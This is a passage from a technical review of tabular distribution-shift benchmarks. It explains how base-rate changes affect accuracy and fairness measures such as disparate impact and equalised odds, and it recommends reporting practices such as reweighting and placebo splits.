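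### Why do WhyShift and TableShift seem to disagree?

Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy gaps in TableShift correlate with changes in the base rate, while Liu and colleagues attribute most large drops in accuracy to conditional shift. Both findings can hold for the same data, because the two kinds of shift are not mutually exclusive.

In region C, the graduate rule's accuracy falls from 74% to 66%. In the training region, the rule correctly classifies 84% of high earners and 64% of low earners. If those two rates had stayed the same, the lower base rate would have reduced accuracy to 70%, so by this calculation it explains half of the fall. DISDE, however, attributes more than 100% of the fall to a change in the link between features and outcome.

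The two calculations group the records differently. One compares people with the same outcome, and the other compares people with the same features. Maia Polo and colleagues use an identity that makes this precise. They measure change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and write

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y).

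For region C, the total of 0.135 divides into 0.081 for the mix and 0.054 for the link, or into 0.082 for the base rate and 0.053 for the features within each outcome. Adding the base rate's part to the link's part would count some of the same change twice.

The transfer from Nebraska to Louisiana looks like a real example of a change in the link that raises the base rate and so lowers accuracy. The DRO variant that probably gave everyone the same answer in Hawaii scored 80.6% in Nebraska and 59.4% in Louisiana. If it predicted that no one in either state had public insurance, the base rate was about 19% in Nebraska and 41% in Louisiana. XGBoost's average accuracy fell by 15.7 points, and a base-rate shift of that size could account for nearly all of the fall if its errors in Nebraska were almost all on people with public insurance. But DISDE attributes 62% of the fall to the link. An obvious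 reason for the link to differ is that Louisiana extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more adults in 2016, while Nebraska did so only in 2020. In the 2018 data, people with the same features could therefore have very different chances of coverage in the two states.

The benchmarks also use different splits. WhyShift mostly compares states and cities, where prices, pay and policies differ. Most TableShift tasks hold out a group of people, such as the poorest children or people with disabilities, which directly changes the mix. An early experiment in WhyShift supports this distinction. For five datasets common in fairness research, Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group by sex and race and tested them on the smallest. These models made only slightly more errors than the best models for the smaller groups, so the link between features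 and outcome seems to have changed little.

Two other sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues tentatively argue for covariate shift using a measure that does not use the test outcomes, so their argument cannot contradict DISDE. They also correlate ID and OOD accuracy across all tasks pooled together, while WhyShift compares configurations within each setting. In WhyShift, ID accuracy explained 75% of the variation in OOD accuracy for New York over time and 84% for the age setting, but between 4% and 51% in the five settings where changes in the link between features and outcome dominated.

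The remaining disagreement is about what to do next. Gardner and colleagues propose research on robustness to label shift, while Liu and colleagues propose collecting better features and data from the new population. Region C shows the risk of treating every base-rate shift as label shift. The standard correction for a base rate of 30% would lower the predicted chance of a high income for graduates from 70% to 50%, close to the true 45%. But it would also lower the prediction for everyone else from 20% to about 10%, although their true chance is still 20%.

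## What do the splits do to conclusions about fairness?

Splitting a dataset by place or time can change the base rate within a protected group and among everyone else, as well as the overall rate. Some fairness scores then change even if the model makes the same predictions for the same kinds of people.

### Which measures depend on group base rates?

Singh and colleagues measured fairness by disparate impact, the share of the protected group with a positive prediction divided by the same share for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, which is called demographic parity. Many researchers report the difference between the shares instead. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) traces the ratio to the four-fifths rule in US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of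 adverse impact.

Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of actual negatives that the model labels positive. Equal opportunity requires only the same TPR.

For a group g with base rate π_g,

share predicted positive = π_g·TPR_g + (1 − π_g)·FPR_g.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses this formula to study label shift that occurs separately in each group. Each group's TPR and FPR then stay fixed, so a model that satisfied equalised odds still does. Demographic parity usually stops holding, because each percentage point added to a group's base rate adds TPR_g − FPR_g percentage points to its share of positive predictions. Asiaee and Aryan prove that parity still holds only if the model is uninformative or the changes in the two groups cancel out.

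Suppose, for example, that a model tested on the Adult split predicts a high income for 60% of high earners and 7% of low earners, whatever their race or birthplace. The base rates below are real, and the other figures are calculated from them and these two assumed rates.

| | White, US-born | Non-white, US-born | White, born abroad | Non-white, born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 26.9% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 23.0% |
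| Predicted high earners | 21.3% | 14.4% | 16.2% | 19.2% |
| Precision | 75.9% | 58.0% | 64.4% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 85.4% |

Equalised odds holds exactly in both partitions, but disparate impact rises from 0.68 to 1.18, so the model appears to favour white people in one partition and non-white people in the other. The differences in precision and accuracy between the groups also reverse.

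Accuracy by group is misleading even without a split. Ding and colleagues found that logistic regression on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. In 1994, about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone in these groups would already be 88% and 89% accurate.

Base rates can also change without affecting demographic parity. If pay rises but people's recorded features stay the same, a fixed model makes the same predictions. Demographic parity does not use the outcomes, so it does not change, but the model's error rates, which equalised odds compares, may. Equalised odds is therefore not the more stable measure under every base-rate shift, though it is under label shift.

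### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A model is calibrated within a group if its probabilities match the outcome rates among that group's members. *Retiring Adult* notes that an imperfect model cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups with different base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Alexandra Chouldechova with a 2017 identity that explains a closely related conflict, between error rates and precision. It follows from the definition of precision:

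precision / (1 − precision) = [π_g / (1 − π_g)]·[TPR_g / FPR_g].

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher precision, meaning that its positive predictions are more likely to be correct. If precision is equalised instead, the groups must differ in TPR, FPR or both.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* demonstrates this with 20,000 simulated people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30% and calibrated probabilities in both. At any common threshold, the first group had more false positives and fewer false negatives. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% gave both groups a false positive rate of 26.9%. But by the identity, a positive prediction would then be correct about 73% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second.

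*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect unequal populations. The best possible model that uses group membership is calibrated for every group, but its error rates generally differ between groups. A new gap in error rates after a split may therefore reflect differences between populations rather than a poor model. But if the groups differ only by label shift and the model does not use group membership, its error rates are equal across groups.

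### Did fairness suffer in the IBM study?

Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness "suffered a lot" under distribution shift. A useful test is to consider a perfect classifier, one that predicts every outcome correctly in both partitions. Its disparate impact would equal the label disparity ratio, which is the protected group's base rate divided by everyone else's. The table gives each pair of base rates with the protected group first.

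| Dataset | Groups | Base rates, training | Base rates, shift | Ratio, training | Ratio, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Black, white | 85.7%, 94.1% | 86.4%, 94.4% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mexican poverty | Young, older families | 39.5%, 29.7% | 41.4%, 31.3% | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Adult | Non-white, white | 13.9%, 26.9% | 23.0%, 17.4% | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Bank Marketing | Under 25, others | 18.8%, 11.1% | 57.3%, 19.0% | 1.69 | 3.01 |
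| African bank accounts | Women, men | 11.1%, 19.5% | 7.0%, 11.7% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Medical spending | Non-white, white | 6.8%, 10.3% | 7.2%, 11.4% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| German Credit | Recorded as women, as men | 64.7%, 71.4% | 71.4%, 93.3% | 0.91 | 0.77 |

In Adult, Bank Marketing and German Credit, the perfect classifier's disparate impact changes greatly, so a similar change in a real model's score would be weak evidence that the model had become less fair. In the other four datasets, the perfect classifier's score changes by 0.03 or less, so a large change in a real model's score would have to come mainly from the model's errors. Singh and colleagues show the disparate impact scores only in a chart and do not discuss each dataset's scores under shift, so their general conclusion could combine changes that a perfect classifier would also show with changes caused by model errors.

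Adult also shows that saying fairness "suffered" can be ambiguous. Among people born in the US, white people are 1.9 times as likely as non-white people to have a high income. Among those born abroad, non-white people are 1.3 times as likely as white people to have one. A perfect classifier is therefore closer to parity on people born abroad, but it predicts high income more often for non-white people than for white people. The makeup of the groups probably explains the reversal. Adult's race column has no Hispanic category, so many people born in Mexico count as white, while the non-white group includes many immigrants from Asia.

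In Bank Marketing, the ratio rises to 3.01 because 55 of about 96 young people in the shift partition subscribed. The increase is too large to be chance, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.5 to 3.6. Disparate impact would be even less certain for a model that predicts few subscriptions. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) had a similar problem with a group of 69 documents. Its ratio averaged 3.56 but varied so much between runs that the paper draws no conclusion from it.

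The German ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.77, below the four-fifths line. But it would be 0.92 if six, rather than five, of the seven people recorded as women had good credit.

A split can also change the difference between groups while barely changing their ratio. In the African data, account ownership falls by about two fifths among both men and women, so the gap between them shrinks from 8.4 points to 4.7 while the ratio hardly changes. Fairness would appear to improve markedly in a study that reported the difference, but hardly at all in one that reported the ratio.

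The mortgage results suggest a problem that base rates cannot explain. Logistic regression had a disparate impact of 0.25, so it predicted approval for at most a quarter of Black applicants, while lenders had approved 86% of them. If the published figure is right, the model was far more unequal than the decisions it learned from. Gradient boosting scored 0.95, but this may show only that it rejected very few people, since 94% of applications were approved and a model that approved everyone would score exactly 1.

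### Why a correction may not carry over

Reweighing equalises the two groups' weighted outcome rates, but only in the training partition. In Adult's training partition, a non-white high earner gets a weight of about 1.8, which is the overall rate of high earners divided by the rate among non-white people (25.3/13.9). A white high earner gets about 0.94. A model fitted with these weights tends to predict more high earners among non-white people.

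Among people born abroad, the same calculation gives about 0.84 for non-white high earners and 1.11 for white ones. The correction fitted on the US-born population is therefore in the wrong direction for them, and could widen the gap in predictions even if it closed the gap on the ID test set.

Singh and colleagues found that reweighing substantially reduced bias in the original population. They describe its effects under shift as similar, but give no details about fairness, such as whether disparate impact on Adult moved towards 1 or away from it.

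Fairness corrections can fail even without a deliberate shift. In eight evaluations covering fields such as lending, health care and education, Narla tested a method that sets a separate threshold for each group. The method reduced disparity in nine of the 14 cases where the original gap in positive predictions exceeded 20 points, but increased it in three of the four where the gap was below 5 points. All five failures among the large-gap cases reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on held-out data. Narla also cites Friedler and colleagues, who found that fairness corrections are sensitive to how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Some of the change in fairness after a split by place might therefore appear after a random split too.

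Asiaee and Aryan propose updating the correction for the new population. Their method estimates each group's new base rate without using outcomes, adjusts the probabilities and chooses new thresholds. They tested it on Adult after resampling the records to change the group base rates. With target rates of 20% and 25%, it cut the gap in positive predictions from 14.9 points to 0.4, while accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0%. The resampling created exactly the shift the method assumes, so the test favoured it. On simulated data, enforcing demographic parity raised the equalised odds gap from about 3 points to 15.

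Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, aim instead for a model that needs no update when the mix of groups changes. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall share of positive predictions can vary by up to 40 percentage points as the mix changes. This maximum equals the demographic parity gap, so reducing one reduces the other. But their guarantee for demographic parity assumes that features and outcomes within each group stay the same. It would cover a move to a region that differs only in having more non-white residents, but not the Adult split, where the income rates within both groups change.

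### What happens between states?

When Ding and colleagues tested income models trained in one state on data from another, they also measured the gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000. The gap varied substantially from state to state and could grow or shrink. Even after they adjusted each group's threshold so that a model satisfied demographic parity in the state where it was trained, the model could still violate parity in other states.

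Ding and colleagues also found that fairness corrections worked differently from state to state when they trained and tested each model in the same state. One method, learned fair representations (LFR), transforms the features to hide group membership while keeping other information. It reduced the gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

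The comparison of one national model with separate state models also included two corrections. The gap is the share of white people predicted to have a high income minus the same share for Black people.

| Correction | National model: accuracy | National model: gap in points | State models: accuracy | State models: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
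| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

The state models kept their lead in accuracy after both corrections. The national model's gap of 0.3 points is an average over the whole country, so individual states could have large gaps in opposite directions.

*Context matters for fairness* used the 2019 income data and measured differences in error rates instead. It trained a separate simple linear model for each state and Puerto Rico, tested each model on the other 50 places, and compared error rates for white people with those for Black people and for everyone else. A national model trained without data from the test location typically had smaller gaps than the local models, perhaps because its training data was more varied, larger, or both.

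The study repeated the test with reweighing and a second correction that penalises predictions for depending on race. Gaps between Black and white people were generally smaller, but the national model still had large ones in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. Chance could easily explain the gap in Montana, where the data include only 20 Black people, and perhaps in South Dakota, with about 50. Chance is a less likely explanation in Missouri, Indiana and Arkansas, which each have more than 1,500.

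A model could have a low gap and still perform poorly. The Puerto Rican model had similar false negative rates across groups because it missed almost all high earners in the protected groups. Only 12% of workers in its training data had high incomes, so it rarely predicted a high income.

*Context matters for fairness* concludes that a model's performance depends on how similar the training and test places are. Its summary of three states doesn't fit that conclusion well. North Carolina, the state most similar to the others, has an equalised odds violation of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for Massachusetts, the least similar. Idaho, which is between them in similarity, has the lowest violation at 0.17.

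*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tested CNACR, a new method for reducing unfairness, on predicting public health insurance coverage. The study trained all the models on California data and tested them in eight states. Three existing fairness methods gave almost the same results as an ordinary classifier in every state. CNACR had the best equalised odds ratio in every state and the best F1 score in five, but it had poor F1 scores in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage rates are much lower. A model that predicts coverage readily would show this pattern, because its false positives reduce F1 more when few people have coverage. The poor F1 scores may therefore come from a threshold chosen for California.

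### Is fairness more stable over time?

Ding and colleagues trained national income models on 2014 data and tested them on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a correction. That gap depends only on predictions, so if much of the change was in pay, the old model could become less accurate without the gap changing. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the gap in true positive rates, which also depends on outcomes, stayed almost constant too.

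Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate that if label shift occurs within each of two groups, the gap between their positive prediction rates can increase by at most the sum, over both groups, of the change in base rate times the difference between TPR and FPR. In the Adult example, this limit is 9.9 points. The limit has to allow for the two rates moving further apart, but here they move towards and then past each other, so the gap goes from 6.9 points in favour of white people to 3.0 in favour of non-white people.

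Chen and colleagues compared their limits with results for men and women in about 1.6 million census records. They moved income models between states within a year, and from 2014 to 2018 within a state. Between states, a statistical test suggested that features such as race and working hours changed more than the outcome, so they used limits for covariate shift. Over time, the test suggested that the outcome changed more, so they used limits for label shift. The limit over time was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Between states, the limit for demographic parity was useful only for some thresholds.

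Chen and colleagues say these assumptions hold only approximately. Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against covariate shift between states, and rising pay with a fixed income threshold would not produce label shift over time.

Chen and colleagues also plot state models from 2014 that became less accurate and less fair by 2018, while Ding and colleagues found a stable gap. Both results can be right because Chen and colleagues compared men and women within states, while Ding and colleagues compared racial groups nationally.

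### Two medical examples

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) splits intensive-care records from one Boston hospital by type of unit. The training data came from 17,641 patients in general units, and the shifted data from 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The task was to predict from the first day's data which patients would stay more than three days.

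The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both partitions. But predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were relatively inaccurate in the general units and relatively accurate in the cardiac ones. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7.

The researchers then corrected the predictions for equalised odds across age groups.

| Measure across age groups | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
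|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds gap | About 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Largest accuracy gap in points | 7 | 0.8 | About 7 | 11.4 |

The correction worked almost perfectly where the researchers fitted it but made unfairness worse in the cardiac units. Changed base rates within age groups cannot fully explain this, because equalised odds would still have held under pure label shift. In the researchers' tests, age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between the units. The reason for admission, which the model did not have, probably matters too.

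The study's other example was a model trained on photographs of skin conditions from patients in two US states. Its accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points in those states and 12.86 points in Colombia. The patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the images all differed between the two settings. If some conditions are harder to recognise, a change in how often they occur in each age group would alter the gap, much as a base-rate shift does when there are only two outcomes. The study does not separate this effect from a real decline in the model's ability to recognise particular conditions.

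### Does it matter if the model didn't cause the disparity?

A drop in approval rates affects applicants whatever its cause. If a lender expands into a region where its model approves a smaller share of Black applicants, more of them go without loans, even if the model's error rates are unchanged. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that disparate impact exists only in relation to a particular dataset. The lender's figure from the old region is therefore of limited use in the new one. The lender can measure approval rates in the new region immediately, but it may only ever learn whether the people it approved repaid, so error rates for all applicants may never be available. Pfohl and colleagues similarly hold that fairness depends on how a policy using the model affects people, not on the model alone.

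Base rates can also reflect discrimination. In the mortgage data, the outcome is a lender's decision, so a perfect classifier would reproduce the ratio of 0.91 between Black and white approval rates, including any discrimination that contributed to it. Equalising the recorded rates does not necessarily solve this problem. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to achieve parity by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies, which test employers with comparable applicants from different groups.

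This is a good reason to report disparate impact in the shift partition, but a change in disparate impact is still not evidence that the model has become less robust. Asiaee and Aryan warn against the opposite mistake, using changed base rates to dismiss legitimate concerns about fairness. In their own Adult experiment, base rates could not fully explain the gap in positive predictions between the two groups. With group base rates of 20% and 25%, a model with the same false-positive and false-negative rates in both groups could have a gap of at most five points. The uncorrected model's gap was 14.9 points, so at least one of those error rates must have differed between the groups.

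## How can a split be built and reported so that base rates do not mislead?

Readers can distinguish a changed base rate from a loss of performance only if a study publishes the figures they need. Most of these fit in a short table, and the researchers can produce them after the experiment without fitting another model.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

1. Choose the splitting attribute, the values to hold out, the cleaning rules and the main measure before seeing any model's score. A search over splits can find gaps even where nothing has changed. Suppose a researcher tries 21 independent splits, none of which affects the model, and chance moves each gap by about one point. The largest fall will average almost two points, and there is a 41% chance that at least one fall will pass the usual 5% significance test. Singh and colleagues fixed their splits in advance. Anyone who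 does search should publish the gaps for all the candidates.

2. Give the number of positives and negatives in each part, overall and for each protected group. Percentages can hide very small groups. In Bank Marketing's held-out months, for example, a false positive rate for people under 25 would rest on about 41 people.

3. Give the majority-class predictor's accuracy in both parts. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) uses real applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent, so a rule that never flags fraud is almost 99% accurate. A model with 98% accuracy sounds good until one knows this.

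4. Give the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) beside accuracy. With these two rates, a reader can work out what the accuracy would be at any base rate.

5. Use exact confidence intervals for small partitions. Suppose a model recognises three of the four borrowers with bad credit in the German shift partition. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 33% to 117% for its TNR, which is impossible. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Gardner and colleagues used in their plots, works directly from the chance of each possible count and gives 19% to 99%. Even if the model recognised all four, the lower limit would be only 40%.

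The next table applies most of these steps to Bank Marketing. The counts and base rates are real, but the model's error rates are invented because Singh and colleagues published none.

| | Training months | Held-out months |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 25,698 | 4,790 |
| Subscribers | 2,912 | 948 |
| Base rate | 11.33% | 19.79% |
| Base rate, under 25 and others | 18.8%, 11.1% | 57.3%, 19.0% |
| Majority-class accuracy | 88.7% | 80.2% |
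| Model's accuracy | 90.5% | 81.3% |
| TPR | 40% | 30% |
| TNR | 97% | 94% |

Accuracy falls by 9.2 points, and both error rates rise. The table doesn't yet show how much of the fall comes from each cause.

### Weighting the test records back to the old base rate

One way to find out is to weight the test records to match the training base rate. Each subscriber in the held-out months gets a weight of 11.33/19.79, or 0.57, and each non-subscriber gets 88.67/80.21, or 1.11. The 948 subscribers then count as about 543, which is 11.33% of the weighted total. The model and its predictions stay the same.

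With these weights, the model's accuracy in the held-out months is 86.7%, so the base rate accounts for 5.4 points of the fall and 3.8 points remain. These shares depend slightly on the order of calculation. If the base rate is changed first, with the model's old error rates held fixed, the base rate accounts for 4.8 points. A model that kept its old error rates would score 90.5% after weighting and show no gap.

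For accuracy, the weights give the same result as putting the new TPR and TNR into the accuracy formula with the old base rate. The weights are more useful for measures such as the Brier score or average precision, which a reader cannot recalculate from those two rates. A researcher could also reach the old base rate by discarding 457 subscribers at random, but weighting keeps all the data.

Weighting works badly when one outcome has very few records. Matching the German shift partition to its training base rate would require a weight of 2.8 on each of the four borrowers with bad credit. Misclassifying one of them would then lower accuracy by 7.7 points instead of 2.7.

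The weights above also do not remove the differences between age groups. Matching those would require a separate weight for each combination of age group and outcome, and each of the roughly 41 young people who did not subscribe would then count almost three times.

Some benchmarks use splits that keep the base rate constant. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes a task on finding tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. Both parts of the split contain equal numbers of images with and without a tumour, so a changed base rate cannot explain why accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%.

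The gap that remains after matching could have several causes. The relationship between features and outcome may have changed, or the subscribers may now include more people of a kind the model always classified poorly. Matching on the outcome cannot distinguish these causes.

### Comparing with a model trained on the new population

A target-trained reference, meaning a model trained on data from the shift partition, shows how well a model can predict the outcome there. *WILDS* gives the example of finding wheat heads in photographs, with European fields for training and North American ones for testing. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to pick out, and even a model trained there would score lower than one trained and tested in Europe. Comparing the European model's scores on the two continents would then overstate how much the shift reduces its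 performance.

*WILDS* therefore recommends keeping the test population the same in both scores where possible. It describes five ways to obtain the comparison score.

| Comparison | Trained on | Tested on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New population | New population | Needs as much labelled data from the new population as from the old |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | New population | May understate what a dedicated model could score |
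| Train-to-train | Old population | Old population | The old population may be easier or harder to predict |
| Random split | Both, shuffled | Both, shuffled | The test population differs from the new one |
| Average | Old population | All groups together, compared with the worst group | Some groups may be harder to predict |

None of the ten datasets had enough data for a test-to-test comparison, so four of them use a mixed-to-test comparison, which compares a model trained on both the old and new populations with one trained only on the old. On wheat images from the new countries, the model trained on both populations scored 63.3% and the model trained only on the old countries scored 49.6%, so the new images were not impossibly hard.

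Tables often have enough records for a test-to-test comparison if the researcher shrinks the larger training set to match the smaller one. The African data have 2,101 records from Uganda. Training the reference model on four fifths of them would use about 1,680 people, so for a fair comparison the second model should be trained on the same number from the other three countries. The German split, with 37 people, is too small for this.

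The three invented regions from the discussion of mix and link show why it helps to report more than one control. In each region, the base rate falls from 50% to 30%, and the model predicts a high income for graduates only. The last column compares the model with the best rule for that region based on the same feature.

| Region | Accuracy gap | Gap after matching the base rate | Shortfall against the region's best rule |
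|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the mix of people changed | +4.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| B: only the link between features and outcome changed | −16.0 | −9.7 | −12.0 |
| C: both changed | −8.0 | −9.7 | −4.0 |

In region A, no rule based on this feature could do better than the model, yet matching the base rate turns a gain of four points into a loss of five. This happens because a smaller share of high earners there are graduates, which lowers the model's TPR. In B and C the matched gaps are equal, although the model is much more out of date in B.

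A reference model trained on target data learns the new base rate along with anything else that changed. The original model may therefore do worse partly because its probabilities still reflect the old base rate. Correcting those probabilities for the new rate before comparing the models shows how much of the gap this explains.

### Placebo splits, control sites and repeated splits

A placebo split divides the same table at random into parts of the same sizes as the real split. The researcher fits and tests the model as with the real split, then repeats this with many placebo splits to see how large a drop in performance chance produces. If the drop is larger on the real split than on all of 99 placebo splits, a drop that large would occur by chance about once in 100 tries.

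In Bank Marketing, the two parts of a placebo split would have base rates within one point of each other about 95% of the time, while those of the real split differ by 8.5 points. In German Credit, the base rates would differ by over five points in more than half of placebo splits, because the smaller part has only 37 people.

Nguyen and colleagues use the same logic in their monitor for harmful shifts. They first run it on many batches from the training population, then raise an alarm only if a new batch gives a more extreme result than nearly all of them. They prove that with K batches, the false alarm rate on unchanged data is at most the chosen level plus 1/(K + 1). With 99 batches and a 5% level, this limit is 6%. But the proof requires them to fix the settings in advance. They note that it doesn't cover their main results, because they chose the learning rate for those using data they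 knew had shifted.

Placebo splits can rule out chance, but almost any split of a large table by place or time will pass that test. A control site is a more demanding comparison. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trains a model at one hospital and tests it at several others, including one with younger patients, one with older patients, and a control whose patients are about average in age and ethnicity. A fall in performance at the control hospital would suggest that moving between hospitals matters even when age and ethnicity don't change, although the hospital may still differ in other ways, such as how ill its patients are.

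Holding out each region or date in turn shows whether one result is typical. The African data cover only four countries, so Uganda would have a one in four chance of showing the largest fall even if the countries were interchangeable. With the 50 states, a researcher could plot each accuracy gap against the change in base rate. A model that recognised 40% of positives and 97% of negatives everywhere would lose 5.7 percentage points of accuracy for every ten-point rise in the base rate, so the states would lie on a straight line. States far from the line are those where the error rates changed. The tests are not independent, because they share most of their training data.

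### Benchmarks that change the base rate on purpose

Some researchers set the base rate themselves instead of accepting the one a split produces. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) does this with 14 datasets that already contain another kind of shift, two of which are tabular. In one, models learn to predict income from 2014 data for Maryland, New Jersey and Massachusetts, and are tested on the same states in 2015 to 2018. In the other, models learn to predict hospital readmission from 2008 records, with tests that include later years up to 2013.

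The researchers leave each training set unchanged and resample the test records to give a randomly drawn base rate, at four levels of severity. They choose records at random within each outcome, so P(x|y) in the test data is the same at every level. If one method loses its lead over another as severity rises, the change in base rate must be responsible. There are 560 pairs of training and test data, including the tests without resampling.

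They used these pairs to test 13 domain adaptation methods, which adjust a model using test-population records without outcomes. The methods often beat an unadapted model when the base rate changed little, but most did worse than the unadapted model under the most severe changes. A method designed to make two populations look alike can go wrong when one contains far more positives.

Garg and colleagues found that two simple additions helped. During training, they balanced the outcomes, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing test outcomes. They then adjusted the finished model to an estimate of the new base rate. When the base rate changed a lot, these steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. On tabular data, the final adjustment did slight harm when the base rate had barely changed. The choice of when to stop training mattered about as much. Using test outcomes to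 make that choice, which is impossible in practice, changed accuracy by about eight points on tabular data and two on images.

The most severe level is far more extreme than any of the natural splits. Under the published formula, a base rate of 40% would move below 5% or above 95% in more than half of the draws. González and colleagues report similar complaints about an older test procedure that moves the base rate from 0 to 100% in steps. Such tests are useful for finding out why a method fails, but they don't measure how often it would fail in use.

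*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud suite to control the fraud rates within groups. The suite has six datasets, each with a million artificial bank account applications. A neural network generated the applications after training on real ones, to which the researchers had added noise for privacy. The applications span eight months, with the first six for training and the last two for testing. Applicants over 50 are the smaller group in the original data and have the higher fraud rate.

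| Dataset | Share aged 50 or under, over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 or under | Fraud rate, over 50 | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77%, 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 90%, 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | None |
| Variant II | 50%, 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50%, 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud easier to detect in one group |
| Variant IV | 50%, 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% in the test months | 1.7%, then 1.5% in the test months | None |
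| Variant V | 50%, 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As in III, but only in the training months |

Jesus and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, then measure the share of fraud it catches. They measure fairness by comparing the false positive rates of the two age groups. Neither measure changes just because fraud becomes more or less common.

They trained 100 gradient boosting models on each dataset. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag an honest older applicant as an honest younger one. Many models were fairer on Variant I, where both age groups have the same fraud rate. Models were no less fair on Variant II than on the base dataset, even though the groups' fraud rates differ much more in Variant II.

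Models caught less fraud on Variant IV than on Variant II, and less on Variant V than on Variant III. Jesus and colleagues attribute the Variant IV result to patterns from the training months that no longer held. In those months, about 85% of the fraudulent applications came from the older group, compared with half in the test months. A model that had learned to treat age as a warning sign would therefore miss more fraud. But Variant II also has an easier test, because age is still informative in its test months. A reference model trained on the later months would show how much of the difference comes from outdated models.

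This example also shows that label shift within each group need not produce label shift overall. The researchers changed only how many fraudulent and honest applications they sampled from each age group, but a larger share of the fraudulent applications then came from younger people, so the typical fraudulent application changed.

### Varying the mix of two populations

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses 12 TableShift datasets to compare a labelled reference batch with an evaluation batch whose outcomes are treated as unknown. Records from the shift partition initially make up 40% of the reference batch and 60% of the evaluation batch. The difference grows in steps until they make up none of the reference batch and all of the evaluation batch.

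A fixed model's accuracy on a mixture is the average of its accuracies on the two parts, weighted by their shares, so these mixtures add no information about the accuracy gap. The study used them to test methods that estimate performance without outcomes. It also simulated data faults, such as missing values, and estimated how much performance would recover after a repair.

The main method gives more weight to reference records whose features are common in the evaluation batch. The table shows its average error in estimating the gain from repairing missing values.

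| Weighting of reference records | Accuracy | F1 | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 points | 0.75 points | 0.44 points |
| By features | 0.47 points | 0.68 points | 0.39 points |
| By features and outcomes | 0.27 points | 0.56 points | 0.40 points |

The errors for accuracy and F1 grew as the two batches became more different. Weighting by features reduced these errors, but they still grew. Using the outcomes as well reduced them further, especially when the batches differed most, but did not consistently help with ROC area. We would expect this if the features missed part of the change in base rate, which affects accuracy and F1 more directly than ROC area, but the study did not test that explanation.

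Its example of a music service is consistent with this. The method estimated how well a model predicted each week which subscribers would leave, and it missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when the share leaving nearly doubled.

### Can the new base rate be estimated without outcomes?

A bank that has just started its autumn calls has no outcomes yet, so it can't calculate the new base rate directly. The share of customers the model flags is an unreliable estimate, because the model misses some subscribers and wrongly flags some non-subscribers. With a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 3%, the bank's model would flag 10.3% of customers in the held-out months, although 19.8% of customers in those months subscribe.

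González and colleagues describe a correction that uses the error rates measured on the training population:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

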